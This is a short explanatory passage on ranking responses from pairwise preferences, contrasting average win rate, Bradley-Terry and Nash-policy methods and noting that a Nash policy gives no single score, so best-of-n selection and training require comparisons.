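Average win rate puts A first, as the Bradley-Terry model would if raters compared every pair equally often. The other two favour C. The Nash policy rarely writes A because C beats A. All three calculations use the same choice rates, so better data wouldn't settle which is right. Frauen and colleagues note that no ranking method is best by every standard.

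Without a single score, a developer cannot rate a response on its own. Choosing the best of 500 responses requires comparing them with each other, and training requires opponents whose responses can be compared with the policy's. A response's quality also depends on which responses it is compared with. The Nash policy still depends only on how often one response is chosen over another, so a 90% preference counts the same whether it concerns a typo or a life-saving treatment.
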